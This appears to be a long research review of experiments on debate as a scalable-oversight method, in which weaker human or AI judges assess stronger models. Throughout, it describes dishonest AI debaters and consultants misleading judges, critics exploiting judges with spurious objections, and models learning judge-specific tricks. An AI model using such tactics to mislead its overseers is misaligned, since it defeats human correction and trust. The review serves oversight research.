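Samuel Bowman, a co-author of both studies, also led an experiment at Anthropic in which people could question an AI model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people then try to get good answers with the model's help, and the researchers use experts or an answer key to check whether they succeeded.

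Five people worked on specialised exam questions and another five on questions about long stories, from the same collection that Parrish and colleagues had used. Those answering about a story had five minutes and could ask an assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, people beat the assistant's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and their unaided accuracy by up to 36. These figures exclude one person from each group who did better alone than the assistant did, so each is based on four people. The assistant was also meant to help, unlike a dishonest debater, which would try to mislead people. Bowman and colleagues called the experiment a simple baseline and wrote of the more elaborate methods, including debate, that "none have been proven out empirically".

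### Whether debate was shelved

The obstacle is the best explanation for why Barnes and Christiano stopped working on debate. They published it in December 2020, both were doing other work within four months, and Barnes gave it as the reason. Irving also knew about the obstacle but carried on. It was decisive for Barnes and Christiano because they had mainly wanted debate as a way to find problems with amplification, and amplification had this problem too.

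Staff departures explain less about why the project ended. Barnes stopped working on debate while still at OpenAI, and the experiments had continued through 2020 even after Irving's role in them shrank. Losing both Irving and Christiano may have made it harder for OpenAI to restart the work, especially since Ouyang and Saunders were working on critiques. Barnes did not tell Filan whether OpenAI's managers had any part in ending the project, or whether anyone there wanted to continue it.

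Weak models cannot explain why OpenAI stopped holding debates between people, which did not need models, but they do help explain why nobody followed up with debates between AI systems. In 2022 the New York University group was still paying people to write arguments, partly to collect examples for training models. The test that Barnes most wanted, of how serious obfuscated arguments would be in practice, also required well-trained AI debaters. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models' accuracy still fell after a few turns of an adversarial exchange.

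OpenAI's debates between people and the proofs that Barnes gave up on can fairly be called shelved. But Irving's work at DeepMind, which he presented as preparation for debate, continued, as did the New York University group's. That group began pilots for longer debates in the autumn of 2022, around the time it published its second null result. In an undated talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman described debates between AI systems, moderated by a person, as his main line of research on the problem.

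## Debates about a text hidden from the judge, 2022 to 2024

In New York University's 2022 experiments, judges could skim the story, and some ignored the arguments altogether. The group's next debates used questions from the same collection but hid the story from the judge, who had to rely on the debaters. Other researchers soon used the same design for debates between language models. The design produced the first good results for debate with arguments in words, though on a task that suits the method.

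### Stories the judge never reads

These experiments used *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of multiple-choice questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The people who wrote and checked the questions had read the whole passage. Other people, working under tight time limits, could answer only half of the questions, so skimming for a key word is often not enough.

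Debate researchers use the harder questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but readers with unlimited time got right. They keep two of the four answers, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most plausible. They mostly choose science fiction stories, because general knowledge helps little with an invented plot. In 91 per cent of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45 and 55 per cent.

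The debaters can read the story and quote from it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical check on these quotations. A program searches the story for the quoted words, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and labels the quotation as verified if it finds them. The researchers tell the judge to trust only verified quotations, because anything else a debater writes may be false.

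Hiding the story also stops the judge from working out the answer without the debate. Khan and colleagues chose this design after debates in which they hid nothing from the judge had mostly failed to help.

### Competitive debaters as experts

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both debaters and judges between February and August 2023. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debating team and six were members of the research group. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. They then took turns writing up to 750 characters, of which 250 could be quotation. Before each round the judge could ask questions and had to state a probability for each answer. The judge also decided when to end the debate.

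To encourage honest probabilities and short debates, the researchers ranked judges by their average score on

log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who says 50 per cent and stops at once scores −1. A judge who asks for two more rounds and ends 90 per cent sure of an answer scores about −0.25 if it is right and −3.4 if it is wrong.

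The group ran 413 sessions. In some, GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human.

| Who argued | Judge accuracy with debate | Judge accuracy with consultancy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

With human debaters, judges were right ten percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The study did not test direct answering separately, but judges starting at even odds would be right about half the time unaided, so debate's gain over direct answering was around 34 points. Debates were about a third shorter than consultancies, and the judge saw only 3.5 per cent of the story on average.

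Consultants quoted more of the story per round than debaters did, but dishonest consultants still fooled the judge 40 per cent of the time. They could choose passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and leave out the ones that refuted it. In 52 per cent of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opponent in a debate has a reason to supply that evidence.

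The mistakes in debates had more varied causes. In 46 per cent of them, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 25 per cent the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply to the other. Better debaters or a required second round might prevent many of these mistakes. Judges' overconfidence may be harder to fix. When they were at least 95 per cent sure, they were right only 88 per cent of the time. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a December 2023 talk, Bowman found it worrying that judges were still confidently wrong on 6 or 7 per cent of questions after months of practice.

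The comparison had some flaws. Participants were not equally practised in every format, because the researchers added consultancy in June and GPT-4 in July, and the group of debaters changed. The researchers also dropped the 2018 paper's rule that a judge should vote against anyone caught lying, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In at least one debate, the honest debater lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

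GPT-4 was a poor debater. About 35 per cent of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3 per cent for people. As a consultant, it was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time in those cases, compared with 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Michael and colleagues noticed that judges were more accurate in debate, and less accurate in consultancy, with skilled people than with GPT-4. Supporters of debate had hoped for this pattern, but the comparison covered only two kinds of debater, and neither difference was statistically significant.

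### Anthropic's agenda

Bowman and Tamera Lanham, a researcher at Anthropic, had drafted a joint research agenda for the company and the university. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) contrasts it with earlier versions of debate, such as OpenAI's, whose rules used recursion to narrow each debate to one disputed objection. In the new agenda, the judge reads a single continuous exchange with no prescribed structure and weighs all of it. The debaters learn what convinces the judge, and the judge learns which habits lead to accurate verdicts by practising on questions with known answers.

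The judge can also leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete case. This was meant to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, because a judge who stays at 50 per cent has not endorsed a false answer. The judge will also turn away some honest arguments, which Bowman accepted because he wanted answers that people could trust, even if many debates ended without one. He acknowledged that the method could not establish an answer if the simplest argument for it was too complex for any human judge, which was the kind of case the 2018 proposal had aimed at.

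Radhakrishnan tested whether Anthropic's Claude 2 was good enough for this research. In earlier attempts at the company, models had failed to engage with their opponents or to stay coherent over several rounds. He therefore had each debater write one argument without seeing the other's. The judge, also a version of Claude 2, scored each answer, and a debater's reward was its answer's score minus the other's. The judge was trained at the same time, on the correct answers to 1,586 questions. He then tested it on 500 new questions, alongside a second judge that had trained on the same 1,586 without seeing any arguments.

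| Training steps | Judge with both arguments | Direct answering | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

The accuracy of direct answering was well above 50 per cent, so the model could guess many answers from the wording of the questions, or perhaps from stories in its training data. The gain over direct answering nearly doubled, but these figures average over weak and strong debaters, so the improvement came from training the judge. Training also made the debaters more persuasive, yet Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their skill and the judge's accuracy. He thought the limits of the models were the more likely explanation. He did not test consultancy.

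### Two baselines for Khan's study

Khan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, and did not train their debaters. A debater wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which could not see the story, picked the one most likely to persuade a judge (best-of-16 sampling). The debates had three rounds, and each side could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants could write 300, so the judge had the same amount to read.

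The researchers tested both AI and human judges. They recruited 30 people and kept 21, based on how well the recruits agreed with each other and explained their decisions, without checking whether their answers were correct. In the main test, the human judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and answers only (direct answering) | 48% | 60% |
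| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Debate raised accuracy by 28 points over direct answering for both kinds of judge. It raised accuracy by 22 points over consultancy for the AI judge, but by only 10 for people. Accounts of the study differ because they use different rows of this table. The paper's abstract compares debate with direct answering. Quanta Magazine compared 76 per cent with 54 per cent in "debate-free tests". The 54 per cent is the AI judge's accuracy with consultancy, though a reader could easily take it for the judge's unaided accuracy.

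Neither comparison is perfect. The human figure for direct answering comes from a separate experiment with 24 questions. The consultants argued for an assigned answer, and none of the hidden-story studies described here tested open consultancy.

Still, the AI debaters now helped a human judge about as much as the university's debating team had. Michael, who had found no advantage for debate in his own experiment with GPT-4, told Quanta Magazine that Khan's group had made the models "good enough at debating that you could start to see some results."

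Human judges also knew fairly well when to doubt themselves. When the researchers discarded every debate verdict in which the judge was less than 75 per cent sure, 65 per cent of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94 per cent of them. This gives some support for leaving doubtful debates undecided. The AI judge's confidence was much less reliable. In a quarter of the cases where swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict, its confidence was above 98 per cent both times.

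Letting human judges question the debaters between rounds made no difference to accuracy. Irving had argued for such questions, and Michael and colleagues had suggested that they were part of the reason their debates worked when the 2022 ones had not. Extra rounds did not help Khan's AI judges either. Hiding the story from the judge therefore looks like the most important change that New York University made after 2022, although nobody tested the changes one at a time with human debaters.

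### Persuasive debaters and persuasive consultants

The finding that did most to renew interest in debate concerned how accuracy changed with the debaters' skill. Khan and colleagues made 20 debaters from four language models by varying how many drafts each wrote and whether it revised them after criticism. They ran a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Every pair argued each question twice, swapping sides, so no debater gained from having the easier answer. The researchers used the results to calculate Elo ratings, which chess players use to measure skill from wins and losses.

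A rating of this kind measures persuasiveness alone, and nobody needs to know the right answers to calculate it. The researchers then used the answer key to give each debater two further ratings, one for when it defended the correct answer (C) and one for when it defended the wrong one (W). When a debater faces a copy of itself, the expected accuracy of the judge is

1 / (1 + 10^((W − C)/400))

For example, the judge should be right 56 per cent of the time if a weak debater's rating is 40 points higher when it is honest, and 76 per cent of the time if a strong debater's is 200 points higher. Only the gap between the two sides' ratings matters, even if both sides of the second debate are far more persuasive than both sides of the first.

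Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as their overall rating rose. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was right more often when the debaters were more persuasive. The same trend appeared with two weaker models as judges. In a smaller test with human judges, accuracy was lower for debates between two less persuasive models than for debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo.

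In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the researchers selected for more persuasive consultants, because the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones.

The consultancy result suggests that rewarding a single speaker for persuasion, as RLHF does, could make verdicts less accurate. If the debate trend holds, rewarding debaters for persuasion would make verdicts more accurate without requiring an answer key. The debate result was also the first good evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie when the arguments are in language.

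In 2019, Irving and Askell worried that debate might seem to work because people are reluctant to lie, and the evidence has a similar weakness. Khan's debaters were commercial models trained with RLHF, which encourages honesty, and they sometimes conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers made concessions less common by using only the most plausible wrong answers and rewriting the debaters' instructions, but they could not say whether the trend would hold for models willing to deceive.

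### The judge who believed consultants

Michael (2024) raised a different objection in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Consultancy may have looked so bad because the AI judge in Khan's study was gullible, in which case a more sceptical judge might have removed much of debate's advantage. The judge had believed the strongest consultants, honest and dishonest together, about 90 per cent of the time. If half the consultants are dishonest, such a judge can be right at most about 60 per cent of the time, by believing all the honest ones and 80 per cent of the dishonest ones.

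The objection does not apply to the results with human judges, who were 78 per cent accurate with consultancy and more accurate with debate. But the downward trend for consultancy came from the AI judge.

Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Michael replaced that judge in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Before further training, their GPT-4-Turbo judge agreed with consultants 72 per cent of the time. They trained it on verdicts people had given in the two earlier studies until its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right. It then agreed with an untrained consultant 36 per cent of the time and a fully trained one about half the time.

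They also trained the debaters, starting from Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate transcripts from the earlier studies and then improved through self-play. At each of its two turns, the debater under training wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each, producing four transcripts. The reward for a speech was the judge's final confidence in the debater's answer, averaged over the transcripts that contained that speech.

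The usual training method would record only which of two speeches did better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches had rewards r₀ and r₁, the model learned to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₀ − r₁)))

Rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a preference of about 80 per cent, and rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 give more than 99 per cent. A narrow win therefore changes the model less than a clear one. Neither the debater nor the judge learned which answers were correct during the self-play.

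After training, the debater beat its earlier version in 82.5 per cent of debates. On 433 test questions, the judge was about 4 points more accurate with trained debaters than with untrained ones. Because this gain is measured between two stages of debate training, it is not comparable to Khan's gains of 28 points over direct answering and 22 over consultancy.

Trained consultants also became more convincing, but the judge's accuracy did not change measurably. The follow-up still found the upward trend for debate with a judge that was not gullible, which partly answered Michael's objection in debate's favour. It did not find the downward trend for consultancy, so Khan's judge may have caused that trend.

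Changes in the two kinds of model during training help explain the difference. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98 per cent of the quoted text in their second speech repeated the first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with GPT-4o, which they had not trained against, but this link was much weaker for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned tricks that worked on one judge. Such tricks are less effective in a debate, where an opponent can answer an unsupported claim with evidence.

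### How much the opponent adds

Arnesen and colleagues also asked which part of debate helps the judge. They compared debate with three forms of consultancy, all using the same trained consultants.

| Format | What the judge does | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single consultancy | Hears one consultant, who is honest half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Hears a consultant for each answer separately; the researchers average the two verdicts | 72% |
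| Double consultancy | Reads both consultants' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | Reads two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points. When the judge read a case for each answer and neither side could reply, the advantage over single consultancy was still 7 points. The other 2 points could come from refutation or from the different training. One-turn debates, which allow no reply, were as helpful as debates with replies.

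This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on opponents to expose lies. In these debates, the judge seems to have gained mainly from comparing two sets of evidence. The trained model was small, and its rebuttals may have been too poor to help. On questions where the debater would have picked the wrong answer, debate led double consultancy by 3.7 points, compared with 0.3 on the easier ones. This may mean that replies begin to matter as questions get harder, but the researchers did not report testing this.

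### What a quotation can settle

Verified quotations give the honest side much of its advantage. Khan and colleagues ran versions of their debates in which GPT-4-Turbo could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Without quotations, a dishonest debater can invent a different plot, and a judge who has never seen the story cannot detect the invention. Khan and colleagues therefore limited their conclusions to debates with evidence the judge can verify. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81 per cent said they mostly relied on the quotations.

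A genuine quotation can still mislead. In one of Arnesen's debates, the question is whether a family is travelling to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money. One debater quotes a character who looks forward to building a community. The other quotes the grandfather, who boasts about the hundred million dollars he has made. The judge has to decide which passage explains the journey. The honest debater also has to find the right passage, and two thirds of the human judges' mistakes in Khan's debates involved a poor choice of quotations by the honest side.

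Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates. This is probably due in large part to the task, since both debaters had read the short story they were arguing about and could usually check a doubtful claim against the text. The honest debater might miss the passage, but finding it takes far less effort than factoring RSA-2048.

The closest parallel to the problem OpenAI's team faced is a question whose answer depends on the story as a whole. In Khan's debates, 26 per cent of the wrong verdicts were on questions where quotations could not easily demonstrate the correct answer. An honest debater may then be justifiably sure of the answer but unable to prove it to the judge, like a physicist who relies on long experience. But the dishonest debater has not built a long argument around a hidden error, which was the strategy that had stopped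 OpenAI's team.

Michael and colleagues also warned that their debaters might have missed a winning dishonest strategy or given up on one too soon. They thought finding one might require well-trained AI debaters. Arnesen's model was small, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

Longer debates about the same stories would not settle the matter because, as Bowman pointed out, the debaters quote something new at every turn, and the judge could eventually read the story and ignore the debate. Under the New York University rules, two debaters could quote all of an average story in 56 rounds. An obfuscated argument with 1,024 steps of 100 characters each would be almost four times as long as that story.

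## Debates in which the judge sees everything, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, researchers have tested debates in which the judge sees everything the debaters see but is a weaker model or a person who does not know the subject. Quotations cannot help a judge who already has the whole text and still cannot tell which answer is right. Debate has helped much less in these tests, and some of its gains disappear when it is compared with a different baseline.

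### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues made the first broad comparison in 2024. They took 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave every question one right answer and one wrong one. In three collections, the judge could not see the article the questions were about, much like in the experiments with stories. In five, nothing was hidden from the judge, and the questions covered college subjects, mathematics, formal logic, very hard science and topics chosen to catch untruthful models. The ninth had questions about images, which the judge could also see.

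Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 made all the arguments, and the judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but direct answering was a harder baseline. The table compares debate with direct answering on the text questions.

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No gain | Debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate better | Debate better |
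| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Debate better | No significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | Debate better | Debate worse |

When the judge could see everything, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues thought that Gemma was too weak to learn from a debate and that Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, was no less capable than the debaters. They gave most weight to the results from the two judges of intermediate ability and concluded that debate helped those judges slightly or not at all. On the image questions, debate and direct answering did not differ significantly.

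Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspected that the judges' training was partly to blame, since developers train models to answer questions and seldom to weigh one argument against another. Telling the judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or lowered their accuracy, perhaps because a weak judge then relied on its own reasoning and ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Training judges on debates might help, as it had in Radhakrishnan's experiment with hidden stories, but Kenton's team did not try it.

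They also repeated Khan's test of whether more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate. They did when the article was hidden from the judge, but when nothing was hidden, debaters differed little in persuasiveness or in how accurate the judge was. Every debater was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, but this advantage did not clearly grow with skill. The ratings came from single opening arguments, so they show that a true case is easier to make than a false one, but not whether a debater can refute a lie.

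*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) compared debates modelled on these with three other games in which a weaker model oversees a stronger one. At a fixed gap in skill, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but success rates in all four games fell as the stronger model improved.

### Debaters who choose their own side

In practice, a developer would want a model to defend the answer it believes. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore studied open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other has to oppose it. They used existing debates in which a debater's assigned answer matched the model's own choice, and did the same for open consultancy.

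When nothing was hidden from the judge, the judge was about equally accurate in debate and consultancy but made different mistakes in each. Consultants were about as persuasive when wrong as when right. In open debate, the judge caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones.

In an invented example, the stronger model is right on 80 of 100 questions. A judge who accepts 72 of its right answers and rejects 4 of its 20 wrong ones is correct 76 times. A judge who accepts 64 right answers and rejects 12 wrong ones is also correct 76 times. The second judge is a safer source of training rewards because it rewards 8 wrong answers, while the first rewards 16. The real results had this pattern, so judge accuracy alone can hide a benefit of debate. With a hidden article, however, open consultancy was the more accurate format overall.

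### When both answers are wrong

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako let every participant choose its own position. Their models wrote solutions to programming tasks and visual puzzles, so both solutions could be right or both wrong, and the judge could give either verdict. GPT-5-mini debated with the smaller GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B debated with Qwen3-4B as judge. Some debates had two competing solutions, while others had one solution and a critic.

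Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in four and won in one. Neither seemed to help, since a judge who saw only the solutions did as well or better in nearly every condition.

The worst results came from GPT-5-nano judging pairs of programming solutions. It approved 30 per cent of wrong solutions when it saw no speeches, 39 per cent after hearing two separate consultants and 90 per cent after a debate. When both solutions were wrong, its verdicts were correct 62 per cent of the time with consultants and 11 per cent with debate. Elasky and Nakasako think two confident speakers who answer each other's objections give the impression that one of them must be right.

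They also counted how often the speeches changed the verdict the judge had reached from the solutions alone. Two consultants changed 4.6 per cent of verdicts. Debate changed 21 per cent, and 76 per cent of those changes hurt accuracy, so debate made about 16 in every 100 verdicts worse. Experiments with assigned sides could not have exposed this failure, because one of the two answers was always right.

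When each debater wrote four versions of a speech and used the highest-scoring one, debate improved on the visual puzzles by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points with the GPT-5 models, while consultancy stayed about the same or got worse. Debate's only win, by 80.1 to 75.0 per cent, came in this condition. Elasky and Nakasako speculated that training the debaters might help for the same reason.

The debates also exposed faults in the questions. Of the 1,140 original programming tasks, 171 had broken tests and 208 had ambiguous instructions. Repairing them raised the judge's accuracy by 20 to 25 points, more than most of the differences between formats. In experiments like these, an apparent error by the judge may be due to a faulty answer key.

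### One solution and one critic

Elasky and Nakasako then worked with Goyal on *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, which appeared in May. One model proposes a solution, a critic says whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Because the critic can agree, neither model has to argue for something it judges false. The problems were harder than before, with 976 from programming competitions and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 set.

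They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8 per cent of solutions are right, a judge who approves all of them is 60.8 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.378, since it never identifies a wrong one.

In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics. The table gives the macro-F1 for each pair of models, with the stronger model first and the judge second.

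| Task and models | Solution only | Open consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles: Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
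| Maths: Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths: gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths: Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight pairings as gains for debate over open consultancy. In mathematics, however, the consultants' speeches made every judge perform worse than it did with the solution alone, so debate's advantage there comes partly, and with the gpt-oss models entirely, from doing less harm. Compared with the solution alone, full debate raises the judge's score by 15 to 19 points on both puzzle pairings and on code with the larger Qwen models, and by 5 points on mathematics with the same models. It makes little or no difference in three other pairings and lowers the weakest judge's score on mathematics by 5 points.

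These are still the best results for AI judges that can see everything, but the code result for the larger Qwen models depends partly on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that separated the May experiments where debate worked from those where it failed. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge had to check what the critic said. Where debate worked, 91 to 100 per cent of the correct verdicts they reviewed after full debates showed the judge checking the solution for itself. With gpt-oss on code, 82 per cent showed this after consultancy but only 31 per cent after debate, where the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The analysis covered only five pairings, and the same two failed both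 conditions, so it cannot show which condition matters more.

Even judges who check may rely heavily on the critic. In the June results, the judge in the larger Qwen pairing scored 0.875 on recall when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since questions the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues suspected that much of the benefit came from the judge "rubber stamping" a better-informed opinion.

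Julian Michael, who had worked on the New York University debates, raised two objections in the comments, one of them about the score. Macro-F1 favours a judge who gives a balanced mix of verdicts, even if the verdicts are random. If half the solutions are right, a judge who approves at random scores 0.50 by approving half of all solutions and about 0.40 by approving 90 per cent. Consultancy makes judges approve more, so it could look worse for this reason alone. Elasky and colleagues replied that on code with the larger Qwen models, the effect would account for about one point of a 14-point gap. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

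Michael also objected that a critic who may agree is not an opponent, and said the method sounded like "a scaffolded grader". This objection is harder to answer, because nobody in these experiments was trying to convince the judge of a false answer. The experiments show that a weak judge can use an honest second opinion, which is useful, but debate is supposed to work when one of the speakers is lying.

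Several things changed between February and May, and no experiment tested their effects separately. The models were mostly stronger, the problems harder and the answer keys more reliable. The researchers had also dropped debates between two competing solutions, because debaters judged only on their own answers had little reason to engage with each other. The critic format alone cannot explain the improvement, since Elasky and Nakasako had already tried having a critic challenge a single solution in February and usually found that consultancy did better.

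### What the replies add

Replies have made almost no difference in these tests, although the theory of debate relies on them to expose lies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one without a significant change in accuracy. In the May experiments, judges in the pairings where debate helped gave the same verdict with and without the replies 94 to 99 per cent of the time. In the June table, the weakest pairing did 5 points worse on mathematics with the replies than without them.

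Once a critic has pointed to an input that makes a program fail, neither the critic nor an honest proposer has much to add. Replies should matter most when the first criticism is misleading or the proposer has a plausible excuse. Elasky's critics had no reason to mislead anyone, and Kenton's debaters were not trained to use a second turn.

In experiments of August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did train their debaters. The judge read a mathematics problem, Alice's solution and Bob's critique. The model learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, but adding a round of debate made up for this. Elasky and colleagues had warned that their own result applied only to verdicts at test time, not to training.

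The main result of the August experiments also appeared only during training. On problems outside the training set, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent with the judge alone. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that and the judge alone. The two-point gain is modest, and Kenton, Janzer and colleagues cared more that accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop.

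In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), accuracy rose, but according to Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. The DeepMind critics did much the same before the researchers limited the length of the critiques. So far, the benefit has depended on rules that researchers adjusted by hand for one judge and one kind of problem.

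### Experts who try to agree

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that debaters cooperate instead of competing. Two expert models answer a question separately. If their answers differ, they look for the crux, the particular premise or step they disagree on, and at each turn either may adopt the other's answer. The judge reads the exchange and decides. In the comparison debates, both experts had to defend their original answers for all five turns.

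The questions came from three collections of expert-level problems, including Humanity's Last Exam. Jiang and colleagues kept only the 620 cases in which the two experts disagreed and one was right. The expert pairs were GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Who or what gave the answer | Average accuracy |
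| --- | --- |
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger expert alone | 64.6% |

Debate's 30-point gain over direct answering is misleading, because a judge answering directly had to choose among all the original options, while a judge reading a debate chose between only two, one of them correct. Choosing between those two at random would have been right half the time, slightly more often than the judges were after reading the debates.

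Disagreement resolution did better, but not as well as always believing the stronger expert. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, contributed very little, because the experts reached agreement in at least 96 per cent of cases in every collection and it accepted their shared answer in 605 cases out of 607. The 62.1 per cent therefore mostly measures how often two capable models persuade each other of the right answer.

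This could be a good way to get answers from models that are trying to help. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and they accept that both methods are vulnerable if an expert is not. Two dishonest experts could agree on a falsehood, which is why the 2018 proposal made the debaters opponents. The result still counts against debate, because the judges were 8 points less accurate after a debate than after hearing the same experts separately. The exchange itself seems to have confused them. In a further test with the first pair of experts, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution with a stronger judge.

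### People with beliefs of their own

Human judges have gained more from debate than most AI judges have, even on subjects where they already held an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. After debate, AI judges given the profile and beliefs of a particular kind of person were 78.5 per cent accurate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

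Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of their judges started with a false belief about the subject. Each person then judged a more specific question on which that belief would probably mislead them. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misread American policy towards them in the 1970s. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

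Debate raised accuracy by about 16 points, to 57.6 per cent. Accuracy in the consultancy group did not change significantly, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. The judges in the debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so their final lead over the consultancy group was only about 9 points. When Carro and colleagues followed the debate with a question on a related point, accuracy was 58.4 per cent. This was not significantly better than chance, though it suggests the judges had learned something about the subject and not just which side to pick.

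The 2018 paper had suggested taking majority votes to reduce the effect of individual bias. Carro and colleagues found some support for this. When they combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debates to 65.3 per cent after. Letting people discuss the debate with each other brought no further improvement.

The AI judges usually knew the facts already, so the researchers had to instruct some of them to hold a false belief. Debate corrected few of these judges. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy under a false belief fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5 to 20.2. The researchers had told the models both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to change their minds if the arguments were good enough, so a wrong verdict may reflect obedience more than poor judgment.

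Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between debater and judge is neither too small nor too large. This fits the 2024 results, but in their own experiments human judges gained the most overall, even though the gap was presumably largest for them. This may be because people are better than small models at following an argument.

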